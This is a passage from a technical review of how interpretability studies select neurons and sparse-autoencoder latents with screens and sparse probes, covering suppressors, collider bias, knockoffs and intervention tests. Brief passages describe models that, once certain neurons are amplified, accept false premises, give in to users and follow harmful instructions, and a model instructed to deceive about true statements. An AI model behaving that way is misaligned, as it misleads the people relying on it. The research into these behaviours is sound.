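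The remedy is to repeat the screen each time the model is refit. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* does this for one of its classifiers. It divides the samples into ten parts and, for each part, ranks the genes using the other nine and tests the classifier on the part left out. The same applies to confidence intervals.

Luijken (2022), in *The impact of epidemiologic methods on findings in studies of causal effects*, gives an example based on heart surgery data. A stepwise procedure dropped eight of 23 covariates from a model of stroke risk. The ratio of the upper to the lower confidence limit for the main effect was 4.8 in the full model and 3.9 after selection, if the calculation ignored the selection. The ratio was 5.4 when Luijken repeated the selection in each resampled dataset, so the selected model had seemed more precise only because the first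 calculation ignored the selection.

Fan and Lv suggest screening on one half of the sample and fitting on the other. This is simple and yields a single list of units, but it doubles the number of texts needed to detect a weak unit. Ranking within each fold uses the data more efficiently, but it measures the accuracy of the whole procedure, not of one list. The lists from the ten folds may differ, especially when many units are nearly interchangeable.

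## How published studies select neurons and features

Interpretability researchers are divided over screening, as are those who build molecular signatures. Some screen every unit first, and others fit a sparse probe to hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. Their goals also differ, since some only need a detector, which a suppressor can improve, while others claim that the selected neurons encode a concept.

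### Rankings and the probes that grade them

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers often ranked neurons with a probe, then graded the ranking by the same probe's accuracy on the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that a good probe can make up for a bad ranking. They studied the multilingual models M-BERT and XLM-R on 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages. The 768 candidates in each layer were coordinates of the vector passed between layers, not neurons in the narrower sense that Gurnee and colleagues use.

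They compared three ways of ranking the candidates:

- by absolute weight in a linear probe on all 768;
- by greedy search, adding at each step the candidate that most improves a classifier that treats activations as normally distributed;
- by difference of class means, summed over all pairs of labels.

They then gave each ranking to both kinds of probe, and also tried random and reversed rankings. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for M-BERT, every proper ranking beat a random one, which in turn beat every reversed one. In the rest, one kind of probe could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking, so accuracy depended more on the probe than on the ranking.

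They also objected that probing finds information that a model encodes but may not use. When they modified the top candidates in each ranking, they found that the model used those selected by the difference of means more than those from the other two rankings, although the difference of means did not excel in probing. We would expect this if the probe-based rankings placed suppressors near the top. But an unstandardized difference of means also favours coordinates with large values, and changing those may simply disturb the model more.

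Gurnee and colleagues responded to the first objection with a search algorithm that can prove, for small $k$, that no other set of $k$ neurons predicts better. The proof covers only neurons that passed the difference-of-means filter, so a better set could include a suppressor that the filter dropped. Many of their case studies use $k=1$, and a probe on a single neuron cannot give weight to a suppressor because it holds no other neuron fixed.

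Sparse probing can still find the wrong concept. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a dataset contains only names, labelled by whether the person is a politician. A probe trained on it cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If the negative examples are random words instead, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general. Gurnee and colleagues look for such mismatches in the neuron's errors. A neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to several things or to something broader than the label, and one with high precision and low recall may respond to something narrower. They recommend sparse probing for locating candidate neurons but say that rigorous conclusions need follow-up analysis.

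### Screening latents

The difference of means now seems to be the usual screen for latents. According to *ICA Lens* (2026), SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, averages each latent over a text, keeps the $k$ latents whose class means differ most, and tests a linear probe on them with new texts. The resulting score measures the quality of the dictionary and does not require a causal interpretation.

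Other studies use similar screens for different purposes. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether probes work better on latents than on raw activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether a probe can learn to detect spam or dishonesty from very few cases. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, looked for latents to manipulate in later experiments, for example on the civility of public comments. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, looked for latents that add or remove objects in generated images.

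| Study | Main models | Candidates | Screening score | Number kept | Probe on the survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | About 16,000 to 1 million latents | Difference of means | 16 or 128 | Logistic, $L_1$ |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3 | 16,384 latents in Gemma | Difference of means | 1,024 | Logistic, $L_1$ |
| Feldman and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 16,000 or 131,000 latents | Difference of standardized means | 16 to 256 | Logistic, $L_1$ |
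| Baker | SDXL, an image generator | All latents at one layer | Difference in share of total activation | At most 64 | Logistic, ridge |

Kantamneni and colleagues screened because they expected a small number of latents to encode each concept. They tested the probes on 113 datasets, imagining a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would pick a latent probe for 14 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Having the option also brought no overall gain when data were scarce or unbalanced. Latent probes tended to do worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for instance in language. These results concern prediction and don't depend on the selected latents being causal. They also don't show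 whether screening helped or hurt, because the comparison is between latents and raw activations.

Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise claim only detection. When they had one to ten examples of spam, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. They acknowledge that their screen can favour latents with large activations over ones that separate the classes better. They kept it because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that normalizing the score helps only when the list has fewer than about 32 latents.

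With so few positive examples, the screen can barely separate latents that respond to spam from those that don't. About 408 latents in the study's Gemma dictionary are active on a typical token. If the probe reads only the last token of a single spam email, a list of 1,024 can include every latent active on that token, whatever it responds to. A detector can still work with such a list, but calling it "the spam latents" would be misleading.

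Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only emails that the model classified correctly, because they wanted to detect what the model believes. Filtering rows this way can introduce collider bias. Suppose the model is more likely to call an email spam if it contains pushy wording. The filter would then tend to discard spam without such wording and ordinary mail with it. A latent for pushy wording would become associated with the label and pass the screen, even if wording and spam were independent in the original emails.

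Feldman and colleagues come closer to asking a causal question. They fitted probes on lists of several lengths and ranked each latent by its median position across the fits. This guards against weights that depend on which other units survived the screen, as in the earlier example where $D$ got a weight of −1/3 only because the screen had dropped $M$. It does not guard against correlated concepts, which can give a latent a high position in every fit. They then chose latents by hand from their descriptions, calling them hypotheses, and added each latent's direction to the model's activations while it generated text. Their score for a successful edit combines the coherence of the text with how closely the activations align with the latent's direction. A high score therefore shows that the edit took effect, but a further experiment would be needed to test whether readers find the text more civil.

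Baker's procedure has a subtler problem, which is that its two stages use different labels. The screen compares image regions that show the chosen object with regions that show other objects, while the probe separates the object from the background of the same images. Wu and Viallon's theorem assumes the same label at both stages. When the labels differ, a latent can pass the screen because it is associated with one label and then get a probe weight only as context for the other. Baker treats classification accuracy as a heuristic and argues that the proper test of a latent is whether it can add a concept to an image and remove it.

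None of these recent studies ranks units by mutual information, probably because it is slow to compute and, in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, predicted no better. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) instead selects latents jointly from the start. It uses least angle regression, which begins with the latent most correlated with the target and then adds latents that correlate with what remains unexplained. Like the iterated screen of Fan and Lv, this method can select suppressors that a univariate screen would drop. The paper concludes only that some physical properties are spread over tens to hundreds of latents, so a suppressor among them would just inflate the count.

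A latent that persists across probes may still be missing from another dictionary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same activations from different random starting points. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The mismatch arises because a single direction holds most of the variance, and each run reconstructs it from a different set of latents. In Gemma-2-9B, where this direction is less dominant, 92% of the top 50 recurred. A claim that a particular latent encodes a concept is therefore safer in some models than in others.

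### Sparse probes on all neurons

*H-Neurons* fits an $L_1$ probe on all neurons without screening them first. It measures each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector that the neuron adds to its layer's output, relative to the length of the whole output. The training data come from 1,000 trivia questions that the model got right ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. In six models, the probe kept between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand. On new trivia questions, probes on these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on equally many random neurons. The probes on the selected neurons usually also worked on questions about things that do not exist, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time, below chance.

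*H-Neurons* also says that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply. When the experimenters amplified the neurons with positive weights, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a doubtful user and follow harmful instructions. This is evidence that the group influences behaviour, but not that every neuron in it does, or that any of them responds to the falsity of an answer. The paper calls each weight a neuron's "marginal contribution" to the log-odds, but weights in a joint probe are not marginal, and suppressors also have weights.

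The labels create a further difficulty. Each response supplies two training examples, one for the tokens of the answer and one for the remaining tokens, and only the answer tokens of wrong answers count as positive. The purpose is to keep out neurons that respond to any factual claim. But suppose one neuron fires on all answer tokens and another fires throughout responses with wrong answers. Write $A$ and $H$ for their activations, each 0 or 1, with half of the responses wrong. The label is then $A \times H$, and a linear regression on the two neurons gives

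$$\widehat{AH} = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}H .$$

The answer-token neuron gets as much weight as the other neuron, although its activation does not differ between right and wrong answers. A univariate screen on the same labels would also keep it, since its correlation with the label is 0.58. The accuracy tests would not detect this problem, because they use only answer tokens, on which the neuron's activation is constant. Screening only on answer tokens would remove the neuron.

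Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, took more precautions against chance. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on computer science topics and, for each field of a reference, fitted an elastic net to the contributions of all 1,769,472 neurons. They refitted it on 20 random half-samples, kept neurons selected in more than 60% of them, and then kept only those with positive weights. The method, stability selection, limits the expected number of false selections $V$:

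$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p} .$$

Here $q$ is the average number of neurons selected per fit, $\pi = 0.6$ is the cut-off and $p$ is the number of candidates. The bound stays below one if each fit selects fewer than about 595 neurons. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron passed.

These safeguards do not address suppressors. A suppressor has a true non-zero weight, so it can recur in most half-samples, and shuffling the labels removes its weight along with all the others. Keeping only positive weights would exclude $A_2$ in the original two-unit example, but only because its weight is negative. A unit that became less active as the nuisance increased would get a weight of +1/3 and be kept. The frequency cut-off can also discard causal neurons. If two near-copies are each selected in half of the fits, neither reaches 60%, although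 the elastic net's ridge term reduces this problem.

Chen and colleagues then changed the activations of the selected neurons while the model wrote references. The table gives the percentage of references in which the targeted field was correct.

| Field | Neurons selected | Unchanged model | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons amplified fourfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
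| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI (the paper's permanent identifier) | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

They say this confirms the neurons' causal role, which is too strong a claim. Switching the neurons off improved three fields and harmed two. Each condition had only about 100 references, so the gain for titles is six or seven references. Amplification had larger effects, but amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles. The random control only involved switching neurons off, so it can't show whether amplifying random neurons would cause similar damage.

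### The hallucination neurons re-examined

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues repeated the hallucination experiment, again without a screen, on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. They used trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical (BioASQ) and web-search (NQ-Open) questions. In Gemma 3 4B, the probes kept nine, eight and four neurons respectively, with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63. *H-Neurons* had kept about 35 neurons in this model on trivia questions, so the number of neurons selected depends a good deal on the labels and the penalty.

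Cavus and colleagues report better detection than the original study on trivia and biomedical questions. Their comparison does not support this, because they compare an AUROC minus 0.5 with a difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, though the figures match those for Gemma 3 4B in *H-Neurons*. A fairer comparison uses the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers) of probes that both teams trained on trivia. The original probe scored 77%, 71% and 71% on trivia, biomedical and web-search questions, and the new one scored 71%, 78% and 65%, so detection replicates at about the same level.

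The more important part of the study is a set of five checks on whether the selected neurons are a distinctive group.

| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of the set above 0.7 | 70% to 100% |
| Overlap when refitted on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Overlap with the top neurons of a ridge probe | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
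| Effect of switching the set off | No larger than for random neurons | 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons |
| Overlap between datasets | Close to zero | Four, one and no neurons in common |

In the second row, the figure for trivia is 0.47, which means two sets of ten neurons would share about six. The agreement would probably be lower on fresh data, because resampled datasets have many examples in common.

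An $L_1$ penalty behaves this way because correlated units compete. Take a linear probe with penalty $\lambda$ and two standardized units whose correlations with the label in the sample are $c_1$ and $c_2$, with $c_1$ slightly larger. Their correlation with each other is $r$. As the researcher relaxes the penalty, the first unit enters once $\lambda$ falls below $c_1$. The second gets a positive weight only once

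$$\lambda < \frac{c_2 - r c_1}{1 - r} .$$

With $c_1 = 0.30$ and $c_2 = 0.29$, the second unit gets a positive weight only if the penalty is below 0.28 when $r = 0.5$, or below 0.20 when $r = 0.9$. At $r = 0.97$, about the highest correlation that Cavus and colleagues observed, this limit is negative, so the second unit never gets a positive weight. A difference of 0.01 can easily arise by chance in a few hundred examples. In another sample, the order of $c_1$ and $c_2$ may reverse, and the probe then selects the other unit.

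A univariate screen would not fix this instability, because both units would pass and an $L_1$ probe on the survivors could still select either one. Instability is also not a sign of collider bias. A suppressor without close substitutes would be selected in every refit, while a neuron that drives the behaviour could be selected in only some refits because it has near-copies. The checks therefore count against any claim that these particular neurons are the ones responsible, but they cannot distinguish causal neurons from non-causal ones.

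Cavus and colleagues similarly accept that the selected neurons can be used to detect the behaviour and have some causal effect on it, but reject the idea that the behaviour has a unique location. The probe results support this, since a probe trained on web-search questions ranked biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.81, even though the sets selected on those two datasets had no neuron in common. The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than they suggest. In the medical model, switching off the selected neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 48.6% to 47.7%, while switching off random ones raised it to 50.4%, a larger change.

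Transfer between domains is also disputed. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models on six domains, including law, finance and computer code, in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* Their probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 when tested in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. They conclude that different neurons are involved in each domain. Another possible explanation is that the probes include suppressors whose relation to the nuisance changes between domains, and transfer scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

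### Screened and unscreened probes on the same neurons

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It predicts four language models' wrong answers to medical questions, using about 21,000 answers per model and the 11,008 or 14,336 neurons of a single layer. The screen ranks neurons by how far their AUROC is from 0.5, in either direction. The first four rows of the table give each probe's AUROC.

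| Neurons in the probe | BioMistral-7B | Meditron-7B | PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top neurons by AUROC | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.863 |
| Equally many random neurons | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.858 |
| Whole layer, ridge penalty | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.739 | 0.815 |
| Whole layer, $L_1$ penalty | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.766 | 0.854 |
| Number kept by the $L_1$ penalty | 3,806 | 1,619 | 1,767 | 3,046 |

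The screened probe and a probe on random neurons both beat the ridge probe on the whole layer, so most of the gain came from having fewer weights to estimate rather than from the screen's choice of neurons. The ranking mattered mainly for sets of fewer than about 50 neurons. The $L_1$ probe predicted about as well as the screened one but needed 15% to 27% of the layer's neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucination neurons are a tiny group.

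The screen was no more stable than the $L_1$ selections of Cavus and colleagues. Vankadaru and colleagues measured each neuron in two ways, by the output of its nonlinear function and by its contribution to the layer. The two measures gave nearly the same detection performance, but their lists of the top 50 neurons shared only one to four neurons. Anyone who claims that the top-ranked neurons encode hallucination would have to explain why the list changes with the measure used.

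Vankadaru and colleagues adjusted the selected neurons in 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant advantage over the controls in any of them. They conclude that the signal is readable but that steering neurons in a single layer does not control it, and they leave open whether broader interventions would. Several of the 16 tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers, so those null results are weak evidence.

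This comparison is based on predictive performance, as is Baker's comparison of a short list of latents with the full dictionary. None of the studies examined here compares how many non-causal units screened and unscreened probes select. Mueller and colleagues knew the true concepts behind their generated sentences, but they too scored how well each method recovered a concept. Wu and Viallon's main prediction is that an unscreened regression selects units the label does not influence and that screening keeps them out. This prediction therefore remains untested in these networks.

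## Tests for telling causal units from spuriously selected ones

Researchers can check the units a probe selects in several ways, from comparing two numbers they already have to editing the network's inputs or activations. Each test catches only some errors, and the choice of test depends mostly on whether the claim is that a unit encodes a concept or that the model uses it.

### Comparing weights with marginal associations

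The easiest check is to list each unit's marginal association with the label next to its weight in an unscreened probe. A screened probe doesn't work for this check because the screen has already dropped the units for which the two would differ most.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a doctor measures blood glucose $G$ to find out whether a patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$), but the patient has eaten a breakfast with an amount $C$ of carbohydrate:

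$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U .$$

The noise $U$ is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and breakfast is independent of diabetes. The best probe on both glucose $G$ and carbohydrate $C$ then has log-odds of $0.4\,G - 0.16\,C$ plus a constant. At a given glucose level, raising $C$ by 10 divides the odds of diabetes by about five. Someone who saw only the weights might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. But the marginal association between breakfast and diabetes is zero, which identifies carbohydrate as a suppressor.

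The four rows below follow the earlier encoding and decoding rules, but also allow for correlated concepts, duplicate units and weak effects.

| Marginal association | Weight | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Not zero | The label influences the unit, or the unit responds to a correlated concept |
| Yes | Zero | Other units carry the same information, or the label influences the unit only through them |
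| No | Not zero | The unit is a suppressor or, if the label is a behaviour, a cause whose effects cancel |
| No | Zero | The unit is irrelevant, or its effect is too weak or too nonlinear to detect |

Another test is to compare the sign of a unit's correlation with the label and the sign of its probe weight. Opposite signs often mean that the probe is using the unit to correct another one. In the earlier example with correlated concepts, $A_2$ had a correlation of 0.21 with the label but a weight of −0.26. A claim that a unit has no association with the label should rest on a narrow confidence interval around zero, not just a nonsignificant test. With 200 texts, the 95% interval for a correlation near zero extends about 0.14 in each direction, so it can't rule out many weak effects.

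Martin and Haufe instead remove collider bias by measuring a feature's importance while an experimenter sets the other features rather than just observing them. Setting glucose would cut its links to both diabetes and breakfast, so carbohydrate would get no importance.

For units in a single layer and a label that comes before the activations, this method gives the same answer as a univariate score, because overwriting other units in the layer changes neither the label nor the unit under study. Martin and Haufe's reasoning therefore supports screening here, although they regard univariate importance as insufficient because it misses features that are informative only in combination. If the label is a behaviour, overwriting units can change the label too, and the two methods no longer give the same answer.

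### Knockoffs

With thousands of units, some weights and associations will be large by luck. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced model-X knockoffs to control the false discovery rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an artificial copy $\tilde{X}_j$ of every unit $X_j$ without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of units with their copies must leave the joint distribution of units and copies unchanged.
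2. Fit one probe, such as a lasso, on the units and the copies together.
3. Compute $W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde{w}_j|$, the size of each unit's weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
4. Keep the units with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

Here $q$ is the target false discovery rate. If a unit is irrelevant, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant units have large positive values. With $q = 0.1$, the 1 in the numerator makes the procedure select either no units or at least ten.

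A unit is "null" if it is independent of the label given all the other units. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) notes that, under mild conditions, the non-null units are exactly the label's Markov blanket. A co-parent belongs to the blanket, so selecting one counts as a true discovery under knockoffs.

We can check this with the two-unit example, where $A_1 = E + U$ and $A_2 = U + V$. If the variables are normal, a valid copy of $A_2$ has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with both $A_1$ and $A_2$, and $A_1$'s copy is built the same way. The copies add nothing about $E$ once the originals are in the probe, so the probe's weights are 2/3 on $A_1$, −1/3 on $A_2$ and 0 on both copies. The knockoff statistics are then 2/3 for $A_1$ and 1/3 for $A_2$, so with enough data $A_2$ looks like a real discovery.

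The knockoff guarantee on the false discovery rate limits selection by chance but does not limit collider bias. In Wu and Viallon's 19-molecule example, a perfect knockoff analysis would select the same 11 molecules as the unscreened regression. Its false discovery rate would be zero, even though the exposure influences only five of the 11.

Knockoffs also exclude units that respond to the label but are redundant. Candès and colleagues point out that if $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$ exactly, all three variables are null, because any two determine the third. Near-copies are not strictly null, but they are hard to select because each adds little information given the others.

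Candès and colleagues criticize univariate tests because, when a few variables determine an outcome, many others will pass merely by being correlated with those few. This criticism is sound when the label is a behaviour that the units help to produce. It does not apply when the label influences the units, because the label's Markov blanket then includes other causes of those units, which a univariate test can exclude.

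In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to the latents of a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews as the label. The autoencoder has 32,768 latents, too many to estimate their covariances reliably, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The procedure selected 129 of these at a target false discovery rate of 0.1.

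Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. Even by the study's own statistics, 25% is too low. Null latents should have positive and negative values of $W_j$ equally often, but 332 of the 512 values were positive, which suggests that at least 150 latents, or about 30%, were not null. The remaining latents may also respond to sentiment in ways that other latents already capture.

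Null latents are expected to produce strongly negative values, though the study also describes latents with such values as misleading. The threshold allowed at most 11 latents to be as far below zero as the selected ones were above it.

The copies also come from a normal distribution, so they are almost never exactly zero, whereas a latent is zero on many texts. One of the top ten selected latents fired on only 5% of the sentences. Swapping a latent with its copy would be easy to notice, so the guarantee holds only approximately at best. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents are associated with the label but not necessarily causally important.

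A univariate screen before the knockoffs would remove co-parents that are independent of the label. The screen would have to use separate data, because otherwise a chance association with the label that got a unit through the screen would also help it score higher than its knockoff copy. *Select-then-Knock* (2026) similarly combines feature selection with knockoffs and tests the method on up to 19,201 gene-expression features. But its benchmarks generate the outcome from the features, so no feature is an effect of the outcome and the bias that Wu and Viallon describe cannot arise.

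### Changing the input

Editing the input can distinguish a unit that represents a concept from one that represents something that usually accompanies it, because the researcher decides what changes. Neither weights nor knockoffs can make this distinction.

| Edit | Concept | Accompanying cues | Expected response of a unit that encodes only the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the concept | Changes | Stay the same | Changes |
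| Paraphrase | Stays the same | Change | Stays the same |
| Inserted cue words | Stays absent | Appear | Stays inactive |

A suppressor such as $A_2$ fails the minimal-pair test because changing the label does not affect it.

Minimal pairs also detect weak units with fewer texts. In the earlier example, a unit whose class means differ by 0.2 standard deviations needed about 1,090 texts per class for an even chance of passing a Bonferroni-corrected screen. If the unit's activations on the two texts in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation between texts cancels out, and about 110 pairs give the same chance.

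Prompt pairs need a control because almost any edit changes the activations of some units. Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts to study subject-verb agreement. Switching the subject between singular and plural changes the correct verb, while switching another noun in the sentence, a distractor, does not. A unit that responds to both edits may detect plural nouns in general.

*Before the Choice* (2026) uses a stricter design to test whether a model represents the consequences of an option it did not choose. Each problem has two versions. In the first, one outcome leads to a reward and another to a dead end, and in the second these are swapped. The option labels and the model's choice stay the same, so a probe that always favours one label cannot be right in both versions.

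In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind on latents. For each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they first ran a univariate screen that compared worked solutions and explanations with general web text, and kept the 100 latents with the largest standardized difference in means.

They then took the words that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. This significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the configuration. These figures include small effects, and Ma and colleagues used the strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which favours positive results. But the effect was large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) for 44% of the 1,400 latents in the 14 main configurations.

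Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what activated each of 248 latents that did not respond to inserted words, and wrote counterexamples. A false positive was a text without reasoning that activated the latent above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A false negative was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

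This is strong evidence that none of these latents responds only to reasoning, but weaker evidence that they carry no information about it, because a thorough search can find a few exceptions to almost any imperfect detector. It would help to know how often the procedure passes a latent that does encode its concept. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents, or mixed with cues in a single one.

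A screen cannot remove latents that detect such cues, because words such as "wait" and "therefore" really are more common in worked solutions.

Probes on image models have the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, they collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. Although none of the second probes' training images contained the object, these probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

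The two probes' weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for sinks and toilets, which often appear together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlates such as roads for cars and grass for horses. The figures probably overstate this somewhat, because the two probes would be similar anyway when the first chose the second's positive examples. Some false positives may also share real parts of the object, as a cow shares legs and fur with a horse.

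Vectors computed as the difference of class means, without fitting a probe, usually gave visualizations indistinguishable from those of the ordinary probes. A screen that uses this difference would therefore probably keep the units for roads and grass. A researcher could adapt the test to single units by comparing each unit's activation on false positives with its activation on other negative examples. A unit that distinguishes these two groups as well as it detects the concept is probably responding to a correlate of the concept.

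### Changing the units

Overwriting a unit's activation tests whether the model uses the unit, not whether the unit encodes the label, because the label precedes the activation and the edit does not change it. The main ways to do this are to remove the unit's contribution (ablation), replace its activation with the value from another input (patching), or add to its activation (steering).

With latents, the edit has to be separate from the autoencoder's own errors. Let $z$ be the latents for an activation vector $h$, and $z'$ the edited latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends

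$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

which adds only the change in the latents to the original vector. If the researcher instead replaced $h$ with a reconstruction from $z'$, the measured effect would include everything that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

The effect of removing a unit has to be measured on the model itself, because removal can change the probe's output without changing the model's answer. In the two-unit example, removing $A_2$ changes the probe's output because the probe gives $A_2$ a weight, but the model's answer stays the same if it depends on $A_1$ alone.

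Tiwari and colleagues measured how removing latents affected both the truth probe's reading and the model's answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe shifted its reading by 24%, compared with 5% for latents that ranked high for both the probe and the model. As described earlier, the second group had the larger effect on the model's answers, so judging latents by the probe's reading would have picked the group that mattered less to those answers.

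Across 800 statements, removing the latents that ranked high on both changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Random damage is unlikely to explain such a consistent shift. But the model had been instructed to deceive, and removing the latents did not make it more accurate, so they influence the choice of "True" without controlling honesty.

Other studies also find that encoding and use come apart:

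- *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores latents by what activates them and by what they make the model write. Only the second score identified latents that steer the model well.
- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that the features responsible for a probe's score in two small language models overlap little with those that drive the generated text.
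- In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing probe directions from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes had effects comparable to removing random directions.

Steering experiments need controls as much as input edits do. Ma and colleagues steered three of their latents by adding twice the latent's maximum activation. Steering one of them lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. The model may use that latent to reason, or such a large push may disrupt the model whatever its direction. Adding a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Replacing the activation with a value that occurs on natural text would avoid the large push.

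Patching between minimal pairs can test both whether a latent encodes a feature and whether the model uses it, with the same prompts. In Delisle and Tan's design, the researcher would first check that a latent changes when the subject changes but not when the distractor does. She would then copy its value from the prompt with the other subject and see whether the model switches to the other verb. A latent that passes both checks responds to the subject's number and affects the verb. If the verb stays the same, another latent may be compensating.

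### An experiment with known features

None of these tests measures how many non-causal units a screen removes, because nobody has a complete list of the causal units in a language model. Synthetic activations avoid this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate them from 16,384 known features in a space of only 768 dimensions. On each sample some features fire, and the activation vector is

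$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ its strength, which is zero if it does not fire, and $b$ a constant vector. Users can adjust how strongly features are correlated, and can arrange them in hierarchies like those that lead to absorption.

The benchmark reproduces a known weakness of real autoencoders. Logistic probes on the raw activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.97, while the latents of the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the benchmark to compare autoencoders, but it could also test Wu and Viallon's prediction.

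1. Choose one feature and let the label be whether it fires.
2. For each latent, measure how much its activation changes when the feature's contribution $c_i d_i$ is added or removed and everything else stays the same. This shows which latents the label influences.
3. Fit an $L_1$ probe on all latents and another on those that pass a screen, and adjust the penalties so that both select the same number of latents.
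4. Count the selected latents that the label does not influence, and the influenced latents that each probe misses.
5. Repeat for several hundred features.

The benchmark creates correlations through hidden common factors, so a feature can be correlated with the label without being influenced by it. The hierarchies should be off at first because they include groups in which only one feature can fire at a time. The label feature could then silence others, which would make it harder to define which latents are causal.

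Superposition makes step 2 a matter of degree. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so adding any feature slightly changes almost every active latent. The researcher would need to set a minimum effect size, such as a tenth of the latent's standard deviation, and should report results for several such minimums.

The theory suggests what should happen as each setting changes.

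| Setting to vary | Non-causal latents without a screen | Non-causal latents with a screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More superposition, by reducing the dimensions from 1,536 to 256 | More, because latents mix more features and suppressors become more useful | Some more, because weakly affected latents pass |
| Stronger correlation between features | Many from the start | Few at first, then more |
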